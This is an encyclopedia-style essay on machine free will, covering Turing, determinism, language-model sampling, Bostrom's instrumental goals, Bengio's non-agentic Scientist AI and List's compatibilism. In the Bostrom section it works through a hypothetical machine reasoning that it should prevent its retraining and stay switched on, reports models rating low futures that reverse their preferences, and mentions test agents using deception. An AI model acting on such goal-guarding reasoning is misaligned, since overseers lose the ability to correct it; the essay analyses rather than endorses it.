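# Whether machines could have free will, and whether the question applies to minds far more capable than ours

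## What it means to ask whether a machine has free will

Free will is the capacity to choose and control one's actions so that they are up to oneself. Philosophers have argued for some two thousand years about what this capacity requires and whether human beings have it, and the debate extended to machines soon after the first digital computers were built. On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. He argued that a digital computer with the right program and enough storage can give the same outputs as any other calculating machine, a property he called universality. If a brain is such a machine, a computer can imitate it. But Turing said that a brain seems to have free will, while the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined".

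Turing saw two ways to reconcile these facts. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the computer lacks nothing that people have. Or people may have free will without their behaviour revealing it, in which case even a perfect imitation of a person would be a sham. He did not know how to decide between the two. On either view, though, a machine that imitates a brain has to look as if it had free will, and he considered making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, since designers can easily build a machine that looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. The philosopher Proudfoot points to an example in Turing's 1948 report, a machine that takes its "random" choices from the digits of π. The digits are fixed, but an onlooker sees no pattern in them. She also notes that Turing said in 1950 that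 some people described computers with a random element as having free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself.

It is less clear what Turing did believe. Proudfoot reads him as holding that free will, like intelligence, depends partly on how ordinary observers respond to a thing. Turing wanted to credit a machine with originating something when it did what its programmers had not foreseen, much as a teacher credits a pupil. Copeland, another Turing scholar, takes the more modest view that a deterministic machine would only give a convincing imitation of a free agent. Turing's words leave room for both readings. Proudfoot's reading raises the problem of whose response counts, because an engineer who understood the machine might not be surprised by behaviour that astonished its teacher. She answers that the normal observer is someone in the teacher's position, who does not know the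 machine's inner workings.

### Will, free will, consciousness and responsibility

Debates about machines often run together four things that can come apart.

A will is the capacity to settle on ends and pursue them, which a pocket calculator lacks because it merely computes answers. A system that keeps to a goal and changes its plan when something blocks the way is at least a candidate for having a will. Having a will does not settle whether that will is free. An addict may pursue a drug with great ingenuity, and many people would still doubt that he does so freely. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) also finds two ideas in the phrase "free will". One's choices are free of external constraint, and they are also one's own, "willed by you", rather than arbitrary. A radium atom meets the first condition but not the second, because it has no will.

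The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common answers to what makes a will free. One is that an action is up to an agent if she was able to do otherwise (alternative possibilities). The other is that it is up to her if she is its source and not merely a link in a chain of earlier causes (sourcehood). Many philosophers require both, and they disagree about what each amounts to.

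Consciousness, which means having experiences, is also distinct from free will. It takes an argument to show that being conscious implies control over one's actions, or the reverse. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed consciousness and moral agency at length but free will hardly at all. Among the few exceptions he cites are Blum and Blum, who describe a "Conscious Turing Machine" and argue that, in a deterministic world, it would have no free will as people usually understand it but could still firmly believe that it had. List's own test for free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

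Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, means deserving praise or blame for what one has done. This desert is basic, meaning that the agent deserves blame because of the act itself, whether or not blaming her does any good. Some philosophers define free will as whatever control a responsible agent must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) separates free will from responsibility, because someone can consistently believe that people have free will and that, for other reasons, nobody is ever responsible. The case for separating them is stronger for machines, because punishing a program that its owner can restore from a backup may be pointless, and resenting it absurd, but neither affects whether the program's action was up to it.

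### Determinism and the main positions

Most of the argument about free will concerns its relation to determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. Even if determinism is true, the future might be impossible to predict, since finite minds might be unable to learn all the relevant laws and facts. Determinism is also stronger than the claim that every event has a cause, because a cause may only make its effect probable. Whether quantum physics has refuted determinism remains controversial. The answer matters less for computers than for people, because even in a universe with some chance in it, engineers build computers so that program and input together fix the output.

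*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true. *Incompatibilism* is the view that determinism would rule out free will. Incompatibilists who hold that people have free will, and that determinism is therefore false, are *libertarians* (a term unrelated to the political doctrine). Those who hold that determinism is true, and that people therefore lack free will, are *hard determinists*.

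Hard determinism is one form of *free-will scepticism*, the view that nobody has the kind of free will needed to truly deserve praise or blame. PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism*, an index page for the literature on this minority position, describes a more recent form that does not depend on whether determinism is true. Its defenders think that determinism would rule out free will and that indeterminism would too, by making action too much a matter of chance.

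### The difficulty from determinism

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version, which philosophers call the Consequence Argument. It runs as follows.

1. If determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past.
2. What happened before she was born is not up to her.
3. What the laws of nature are is not up to her either.
4. So what follows from these things, including her present acts, is not up to her.

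Compatibilists usually dispute the notion of ability behind "up to her". Older compatibilists said that a person is able to do otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. This conditional can be true even if determinism is true, because a different choice would have led to a different act. But it is also true of some people who plainly lack the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Luke, whose agoraphobia makes him unable even to choose to go outside. He is not free to go, even though he would have gone if he had chosen to.

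In a subtler reply, David Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, or do something that causes one to break, but argued that a person may be able to raise her hand even though some law would have been different if she had. Lewis thought that only the first kind of ability is incredible, and that a compatibilist needs only the second. Critics answer that an ability this weak would not distinguish an ordinary determined person from Luke. The encyclopedia concludes that compatibilists have yet to find an account of ability that clearly excludes phobic agents and includes some agents who are merely determined.

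The argument that determinism rules out free will applies to a programmed machine even if the universe as a whole is not deterministic. The machine's designers wrote the program, its users supplied the input, and together these determine the output. A compatibilist will reply that humans did not choose their genes or upbringing either.

### The difficulty from chance

Suppose instead that determinism is false, and that an agent decides to steal. Until the moment of decision, there was a real chance that she would refrain. In a second possible world, exactly like the actual one up to that moment, she does refrain. She has the same character in both worlds and has weighed the same reasons with the same care. Since nothing about her differs before the decision, nothing about her explains why she steals in one and refrains in the other. The difference looks like luck, and it is hard to see how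 she could be responsible for a matter of luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* calls this the problem of luck, and adds the objection that indeterminism gives an agent nothing of value that she could not have in a deterministic world. Libertarians therefore have to explain where chance enters and how the agent stays in control of it. Some hold that a free act has no cause. Others say that the agent herself causes it, and that no chain of events could take her place as the cause. Still others say that her reasons cause the decision without making it certain. Alfred Mele has worked out a version that places the chance earlier. Which considerations come to mind while a person deliberates may be undetermined, but her judgement can then settle the decision in the ordinary way. This protects her control at the moment of choice.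 But her decision may then follow from thoughts whose arrival was not up to her, which is the kind of thing incompatibilists object to in determinism.

Neither difficulty is peculiar to people. Present-day AI systems combine a determined process with a random one, so they run into both.

### How a language model produces an action

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A neural network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. Developers keep the network's numerical settings, called weights, constant after training, so the same text gives the same scores. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities,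 adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When a company uses the model as an agent, some of the tokens form commands, such as one to send an email, and other software carries them out.

Suppose a model that manages someone's correspondence must produce either "reply", which has a score of 0.85, or "wait", which has a score of 0. Since *e* to the power 0.85 is about 2.34 and *e* to the power 0 is 1, the probability of "reply" is 2.34 divided by 3.34, or 70 per cent, and the probability of "wait" is 30 per cent.

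To make the draw, the computer calls on a random-number generator. In most cases this is a piece of ordinary arithmetic that starts from a number called the seed and turns out a series of further numbers, between 0 and 1, with no visible pattern. The rule is that a number below 0.70 gives "reply" and anything else gives "wait". Say that seed 7 produces 0.42. The model replies. If an engineer restores the same text and weights and sets the seed to 7 again, the generator produces 0.42 again and the model replies again, on the thousandth run as on the first. Say that seed 8 produces 0.91; with that seed the model always waits. Over a large number of different seeds, about 70 runs in 100 end in a reply. (Large commercial services do not always repeat themselves so exactly, because their chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. That is an engineering nuisance and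 gives the model no extra control.)

The seed is one more fact about the past that the model did not control. Once it is included with the text and the weights, everything that follows is fixed, even though the 70 and 30 per cent can make it look as though two courses were open to the model. This is a modern form of Turing's π machine. If an engineer replaced the arithmetic with a Geiger counter and a piece of radium, perhaps nothing would fix the draw in advance, but the difficulty from chance would apply instead. As Proudfoot says of the roulette wheel, such a machine could have behaved differently only in that the wheel might have stopped elsewhere. Aaronson thinks that some kinds of unpredictability bear on freedom, but he excludes this kind because he counts a system whose behaviour follows known probabilities as mechanistic.

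The probabilities depend on the content of the options, even though the draw itself does not. If the email came from a hospital and asked for an answer within the hour, the network might put "reply" at 98 per cent. Any free will in such a system would have to lie in how the computation that sets these probabilities responds to reasons.

### What greater intelligence might change

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. Turing raised this prospect at the end of his talk, saying that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He worried about humiliation and danger but did not ask what such a mind would mean for free will.

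Greater capability seems at first to make no difference to whether a machine could have free will. Neither of the two difficulties depends on how clever the agent is. A machine could be a million times faster and better informed than any person, and its acts would still either follow from its program, input and random seed or depend partly on chance. If greater capability matters, it must matter in some other way, and there are two candidates.

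Many accounts of free will are based on abilities that come in degrees, such as understanding reasons, foreseeing consequences or revising one's aims. A mind far more capable than ours might have more of these abilities and so be freer than any human being. It could also be less free, if always seeing the best course left it no real alternative to taking it.

Greater capability may make the question of free will inapplicable, which is different from making the answer "no". We learn something about a man acting under a compulsion when we call him unfree, because he is the kind of being that can be free, whereas a stone is neither free nor unfree. People formed the idea of free will to describe creatures who hesitate, give in to temptation and find out what they will do partly by deciding it. A far more capable mind might do none of these things, and then it would be unclear what we could learn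 about it from either answer.

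## Whether a superintelligence would have a will at all

Something can have free will only if it has a will. People take for granted that humans have wills, but a machine could conceivably be brilliant at answering questions and have no goals of its own. Whether a superintelligence would have a will depends partly on how it works and partly on how strictly we define "will".

### What a will might require

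On the least demanding account, having a will is just goal-directed behaviour, which means keeping to a goal despite obstacles. A machine that runs a city's water supply would have a will on this account if it kept the pressure in the pipes steady by opening another valve when a pump failed and drawing on a different reservoir in a drought. The account may be too weak, since a thermostat also keeps a room near a set temperature, and few people would credit it with a will.

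On a stronger account, a will requires stable preferences that guide plans. The water machine would have to rank outcomes it has never met, such as a brief loss of pressure and a slight risk of contamination. It would have to rank them the same way next week, however an engineer worded the choice, and its plans would have to follow the ranking. Decision theorists look for two properties in preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent whose preferences have both properties behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and favoured the higher numbers. Human preferences often lack these properties, so a will can hardly require perfect coherence, but a system whose rankings changed with every rewording would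 have no settled preferences.

A perfectly coherent agent might still lack the second-order volitions that Frankfurt (1971) describes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. In Frankfurt's terms, as Sider explains them in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that succeeds in moving her to act. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt's example is a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want to take it. She wants to have the desire without wanting it to be her will. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a certain desire be one's will. An addict who hates his addiction has a second-order volition, because he wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves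 him. When that desire loses, his will is not the will he wants to have, and so Frankfurt says it is not free.

Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a being he calls a *wanton*, who acts on his desires without caring which of them wins. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants. He has a will by Frankfurt's definition, since some desire moves him, but there is no will that he wants to have. So a being can have a will in Frankfurt's sense without second-order volitions, but it needs them to have a will that could be free. To have them, the water machine would have to represent its own motives and prefer some of them to others, and greater skill at moving water would not give it this ability. It might, for example, register that its concern for cost keeps overriding its concern for purity, and want purity to prevail.

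### Why almost any goal leads to the same means

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can predict some of what a superintelligent agent would pursue even if we know almost nothing about its final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He holds that nearly any level of this skill could be combined with nearly any final goal, such as calculating the digits of π, though some philosophers think that reason would rule certain goals out. But he argues that many intelligent agents would probably try to survive, keep their final goals unchanged, think better, improve their technology and gain resources, because doing so helps with many different final goals.

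The argument about keeping goals unchanged matters most for the will. Suppose that the water machine's final goal is steady pressure for the next hundred years, and that its engineers plan to retrain it to minimise cost. It estimates a 95 per cent chance of steady pressure if it keeps its present goal and a 60 per cent chance if they retrain it. It has to judge both futures by its present goal, because it does not yet have the other one. Retraining would lower the chance of steady pressure by 35 percentage points, so the machine has a reason to prevent it. This holds even if the machine does not fear change or feel attached to its goal. Similar reasoning gives it a reason to stay switched on. Bostrom thinks that for software the goal matters more than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little need to protect any particular copy.

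He also limits the argument to goals that extend into the future, and to final goals, because any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. Even a final goal may change. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain, or drop part of a goal if that part takes a lot of storage and rarely makes a difference. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion.

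An agent that wants compassion to move it has the sort of second-order volition Frankfurt had in mind. A machine that merely guards its goal is a harder case. The water machine wants steady pressure to remain the goal that moves it, which technically meets Frankfurt's definition, so it is not quite a wanton. But it guards the goal only because doing so serves the goal, much as it would guard a pump. Unlike the addict, who can side against his strongest desire, a machine with one final goal has nothing else to side with. It could follow Bostrom's reasoning perfectly without ever considering whether the goal was worth having.

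Bostrom warned against reading human psychology into these tendencies. Stephen Omohundro, who had written about them earlier, called them "drives", but Bostrom thought the word suggested an inner tug that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom begins with an agent that already has a final goal and works out what follows. He does not show that a highly intelligent system must have such a goal, which is the main gap in his argument on the question of whether a superintelligence would have a will.

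### Intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say they think a superintelligence need not have a will. They accept that agents with almost any goal would be likely to seek survival and power, and they propose to avoid the danger by building a highly capable system that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. If an engineer asked whether a chemical would contaminate a reservoir, the system would give a probability and an explanation. Its developers would train it only to get such probabilities right, not to please people or bring anything about. Because this training problem has a single best solution, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring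 the system closer to the right probabilities, whereas more power makes an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They say a person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, however intelligent she is. But such a person plainly has a will, so a superintelligence that could not act on the world might have one too. Whether the Scientist AI would have a will depends on whether it would have goals.

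The best reason to think that a superintelligence could lack goals of its own is that working out how to achieve an end is different from wanting it. A historian can explain how a defeated general might have won without wishing that he had. A machine could likewise work out how to keep the water pressure steady without caring whether anyone acted on the answer. If so, a machine could have even the skill at planning that Bostrom counts as part of intelligence without having a goal. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system can predict people's behavior by modeling them as agents without being an agent itself.

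Bengio and colleagues also concede that a Scientist AI could easily be made part of a system that pursues goals. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, feed in the results and ask again. The whole system would then pursue the goal, although the Scientist AI itself had not changed. This is a real worry about misuse, but on the question of the will it favours Bengio and colleagues, because the goal comes from the person who runs the loop, and the Scientist AI does not carry on if she stops asking.

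A harder objection is that understanding is itself a goal. No finite machine can examine every theory, so something has to steer its search towards the promising ones. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe both reasoning and planning as searches for the best answer among a vast number. If the machine came to pursue accuracy as an end, it would have the reasons Bostrom describes for acquiring more computers. It might also make its predictions come true, as when an election forecast sways voters. Bengio and colleagues propose a fixed training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. They would also have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. It would then gain nothing by changing the real world to fit its predictions. Its search would still have a direction, so it might still have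 a will on a very weak account. But stronger accounts require a preference for some states of the world over others, which the system would lack.

Nobody knows whether these precautions would hold in a superintelligence, because the Scientist AI is still a research plan. But the plan does show that we can't infer a will from great intelligence without a further argument, which Bostrom does not supply. If a Scientist AI worked, it would be neither free nor unfree, like a stone, however much it knew. A superintelligence without a will may still be unlikely. Bengio and colleagues say that the leading companies are concentrating on agents, and that commercial and military competition favours systems that act more independently.

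### Telling an agent from a device

If a developer built a superintelligence, outsiders might have to judge from its behaviour alone whether it had a will. One approach starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means explaining a system's behaviour by the beliefs and goals it would be rational for it to act on. The stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a curve, whereas physics explains the curve directly.

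Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two kinds of explanation into a calculation. An observer describes a system as a device by saying how its outputs depend on its inputs. She describes it as an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system acts more or less as the goal requires. Let *D* be the probability that all the device descriptions, averaged together, gave to what the system actually did, and let *G* be the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with no leaning either way, Bayes' rule gives

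P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the type of square ahead and the previous move. For the agent descriptions, the program worked out the best moves towards each balloon and allowed for a chance of a mistake at every step. The scores below are minus the natural logarithms of *D* and *G*, so a lower score means a better prediction.

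| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

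When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times more probable than the device descriptions did (*e* to the power of the 6.85 difference in scores). The clumsy 66-step route was also classified as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach. The random walk had a 92 per cent probability of being a device's, though neither type of description predicted it well.

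The measure can miss an agent whose goals the observer has not allowed for. When the goal changed, the agent description won only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that switch goals. Without that allowance its score was 92.14, and the device description won. An observer who could not imagine a superintelligence's goals might likewise take it for a device. The result also depends on the observer's computing power. With no limit on it, an observer could describe any agent as a device that contains a program for simulating agents, and this would lengthen the description by only a bounded amount. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and present their measure as relative to the observer.

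They also think that the intentional stance can be appropriate for a system that only reacts. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. List is stricter about a chess computer. He argues that it can be described as a rule that takes each position to the next, so saying that it chooses would be an over-interpretation. But the rule is to make whichever move scores highest by the program's own measure, and he allows in a note that this description may not really eliminate the language of choice. The dispute matters less for a superintelligence, because List agrees that treating a system as an agent is justified if it is too complex to explain in any other way. Even so, a good score on the test would show only that a system's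 behaviour is goal-directed.

### Whether present models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed language models two of these at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent.

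They next fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models do not always repeat their answers, the utility of an outcome *x* was a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the preferences are not coherent.

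Larger models fitted better. One check was for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Two further experiments bear on whether the models' preferences guide their plans. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which the starting situation affects the chance of a good or bad ending. One start might give a 70 per cent chance of the good ending, and another 20 per cent. Larger models tended to value the starting situations for the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models had drawn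 on some understanding of which situations lead to which endings. The second experiment used open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model's answers are a collection of unrelated biases. They are weaker evidence of a will, because almost all the models' outputs were statements about imaginary choices. Even the largest models named something other than their supposed favourite in up to two-fifths of the open questions. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's answers implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, although the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. They conclude that it has hidden values. It may instead have no settled view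 and produce different text depending on how it is asked.

The preferences of different models also grew more alike as the models grew larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused this. The finding helps critics who say that a model has no values of its own and only reflects what people have written. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require that an agent's actions stem from what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and they therefore judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents. But people also take many of their values from a shared culture, so a common origin does not by itself show that a preference is not one's own.

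In the experiment that comes closest to Frankfurt's hierarchy, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had flipped, and measured how the model rated those futures. The larger the model, the more it tended to give low ratings to futures that reversed its strongest preferences. Bostrom's argument predicts this pattern, but so does the hypothesis that the model imitates human writers, who seldom want their values rewritten. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

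The models they studied date from early 2025 or before, so saying that the trend continues in today's much more capable models would be an extrapolation. Researchers also have not agreed on what the method measures. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the method to study models' preferences about education, but still describes whether AI systems have values as an open question.

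### Acting only when someone asks

The philosopher Sven Nyholm raised a different doubt in 2018. He argued that machines such as automated cars and weapons do not act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do, and that we should see their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans are in charge. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier applied the idea to chatbots. A language model writes nothing until someone prompts it, and the user has to choose the right prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. In her view, the user and the model together are the agent that produces the text.

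List replies that a system may be an agent during some periods and not others. A hibernating animal is still the kind of thing that acts, and a program on standby may be similar. He also imagines a military drone that is ordered to watch a coastline for a long time and has to assess threats nobody defined in advance. He concludes that taking the initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

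Part of the objection has become less persuasive as people hand over longer tasks. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This figure measures human working time, not how long the model ran, and METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But a user who hands over two days' work in one instruction is not choosing each step, so van Lier's picture of constant prompting and correction fits such a case badly.

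The objection still has force if it concerns who sets the end, because a person chose the task however long the system runs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make this point about a Mars rover, which can do astonishing things by itself but does not decide whether to explore. Employees also work on tasks that others set, but they have ends of their own and can refuse. In tests, some AI agents have pursued a goal they were given by taking steps that nobody requested, including deception. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, regards this as anecdotal evidence of the instrumental goals that Bostrom predicted. Such steps show that a system can choose its own means, but to show that it had also chosen an end, it would have to pursue the same aim across many different tasks, including tasks where that aim conflicted with the user's request.

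## The view that machines can be free in the way people are

A machine that has a will might still lack freedom, because its program and inputs fix everything it does. Compatibilists usually respond by weakening or dropping the requirement that a free agent be able to do otherwise. List keeps the full requirement and argues that a machine with a deterministic program can meet it. He holds machines to the same standard as people and requires no special ingredient, since people are themselves made of cells that have no minds of their own.

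### List's three conditions

A factory might use a program to buy parts. If a supplier offers the program ten thousand bearings at a discount, it has to accept or refuse.

List's first condition is *intentional agency*. The program must act on beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which rank the ways things could be. For example, it might represent that the factory will run out of bearings in March, and rank a full warehouse above an empty one. Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs, since the models give inconsistent answers and may only be producing statistically likely text. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that language models contain representations of places and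 dates, and that these changed little when the prompt was reworded.

Dennett sometimes wrote as if being an agent meant nothing more than having behaviour that the intentional stance predicts well. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. For him, a successful explanation is only evidence of agency, not what agency consists in. He wants freedom to be a fact about the system rather than about whoever is explaining it.

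The second condition is *alternative possibilities*. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires assumes that the agent had several options, evaluated them and picked one on that basis. If an auditor asks why the program bought the bearings, she wants to know why it bought them instead of waiting. List concludes that we can't explain a system's behaviour in this way and also deny that it had options. He rejects the objection that the options are a useful fiction, arguing that we believe in electrons because our best physics needs them, and should believe in the options that our best theories of behaviour need for the same reason.

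The third condition is *causal control*, which means that the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. List gives two tests:

1. If the agent had not had the intention, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had the intention in other, similar circumstances, it would perform the action there too.

His example is raising an arm to vote. The intention to vote "yes" passes both tests. The exact pattern of firing neurons behind it fails the first, because without that pattern a slightly different one would probably have produced the same intention, and the arm would still have gone up. So the intention is a better candidate for the cause than the neurons, even though it consists of nothing more than them. The purchasing program would pass if it bought bearings when it aimed to stock up, however the supplier worded the offer, and did not buy them otherwise. If some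 odd string of characters in the supplier's message made it buy regardless of its aims, that purchase would fail the first test and would be more like a reflex.

### Fixed in detail, open to the agent

The second condition is the hard one for a deterministic machine to meet. If only one sequence of events is physically possible, then only one action seems possible for the agent. In an earlier paper, *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), List denies that this follows.

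A small model shows why. Suppose the purchasing program has four detailed states, or micro-states. Micro-state 1 always leads to 3, and micro-state 2 always leads to 4. When we explain the program as an agent, we treat 1 and 2 as the same state, "undecided", while 3 is "accept" and 4 is "refuse".

| Micro-states | The same history, described as an agent's |
| --- | --- |
| 1, then 3 | undecided, then accept |
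| 2, then 4 | undecided, then refuse |

List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. The two histories in the left-hand column differ from the start, so the system is deterministic. The histories in the right-hand column match at first and then diverge, so the same system is indeterministic when we describe it as an agent. An action is possible for the agent at a given moment if the agent performs it in at least one possible history that matches the actual one up to that moment. While the program is undecided, both accepting and refusing are possible. List's own diagram has six starting states and runs for five moments, but it works the same way.

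Philosophers say that the agent's state in one column *supervenes* on the micro-state in the other, meaning that it cannot change unless the micro-state does. They also call the agent's state *multiply realisable*, meaning that many micro-states can amount to the same state of the agent.

Grouping states together does not always create openness. If micro-state 2 led to 3 as well, "undecided" would always lead to "accept", and the program would have no alternative under either description. List accepts that determinism in psychology would rule out free will in his sense, though he thinks determinism in physics would not. He doubts that human psychology is deterministic, because genes, upbringing and education seem only to make some behaviour more likely. We can't assume the same about a machine, since its engineers may have built it so that its goals and information settle every choice.

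### Whether the openness is only ignorance

One objection is that "undecided" leaves two outcomes open only because it omits the program's micro-state. The program is in either micro-state 1 or micro-state 2, and anyone who knew which could predict the outcome. The weather is open in the same way, but nobody thinks it is free. Today's temperature, pressure and wind might be followed by a storm or by a clear sky, depending on where the individual molecules are.

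List himself makes the comparison with the weather, saying that meteorologists leave out the molecules to capture the important regularities, not because they are ignorant. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a critic, reproduces the passage in Why Evolution Is True's *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019). An engineer who discovers that the program is in micro-state 1 learns that it will accept, but being undecided is still compatible with either outcome. List and Marcus Pivato also argue formally in *Emergent Chance* (2014) that chance at a higher level of description is objective and does not reduce to the probabilities people use when they lack information.

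List can accept that the weather is open, because it still fails his other two conditions for free will. It has no goals, and it has no intentions that affect whether it rains. *The naturalistic case for free will part 3* (LSE, 2019) claims that free will is as real as weather, markets and economies. List's reply works, but it means that openness contributes rather little to freedom, since the weather is open too.

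The complaint still applies if everybody knows that the program is in micro-state 1. In every history in which the program refuses the offer, it starts from micro-state 2. List has shown that a program in the same state of indecision might refuse, but he needs a reason to think this is enough to show that the program in micro-state 1 could refuse now.

List finds one in the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of something". I can fly to Paris in view of the timetable, but perhaps not in view of my bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she means in view of his capacities as an agent, not the position of every particle in his body. List is probably right about what the judge means. But an incompatibilist will say that she has left out the facts that would excuse the murderer, and a point about the meaning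 of "can" does not show that she was entitled to ignore them.

Other philosophers have made related criticisms of List's view. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that a system can be deterministic in detail and open at a higher level, but argues that our ordinary judgements about what people can do also depend on microscopic physical facts, because people have bodies. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further, claiming to show that physical determinism, combined with assumptions List accepts, makes it impossible to do otherwise. So the small model shows that List's position is consistent, but not that the kind of possibility it describes is the kind freedom requires.

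The problem of chance also returns. If both outcomes are open while the program is undecided, it is unclear why its accepting is more than a fluke. List answers that we should distinguish what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. Refusing may be possible even when accepting is the only option that fits the program's beliefs and desires, and in that case the program accepts for a reason.

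This answer works well when the reasons clearly favour one side, but less well when they don't. The language model in the earlier example replied to an email on seed 7 and waited on seed 8. If we group the two seeds together as "undecided", we get List's model exactly, but a number unrelated to the language model's reasons determines which action it takes. List's tests for control don't exclude this, because they concern whether the intention controls the action, not how the intention arose. He mentions a stricter definition of being able to do otherwise, which also requires that the agent would succeed if it tried. This doesn't help either, since the seed may determine what the language model tries to do.

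### The thermostat and the chess program

List holds that we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than not doing so. Without this requirement, defining free will in terms of beliefs, desires and options might seem to put it everywhere. Even a thermostat could be said to "believe" that the room is too cold, "want" it warmer and "choose" to turn on the heating. But the thermostat fails List's test, because a mechanical account of it is simple and complete, and describing it as making choices explains nothing more.

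The same standard excludes the chess computer, since we can explain its play with a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. The small model gives another reason. If the position on the board always settles the move, the program has no other move open to it, even at the level where we describe it as a player. But we have no workable way to explain a person's behaviour without talking about her choices, and List allows that the same could be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

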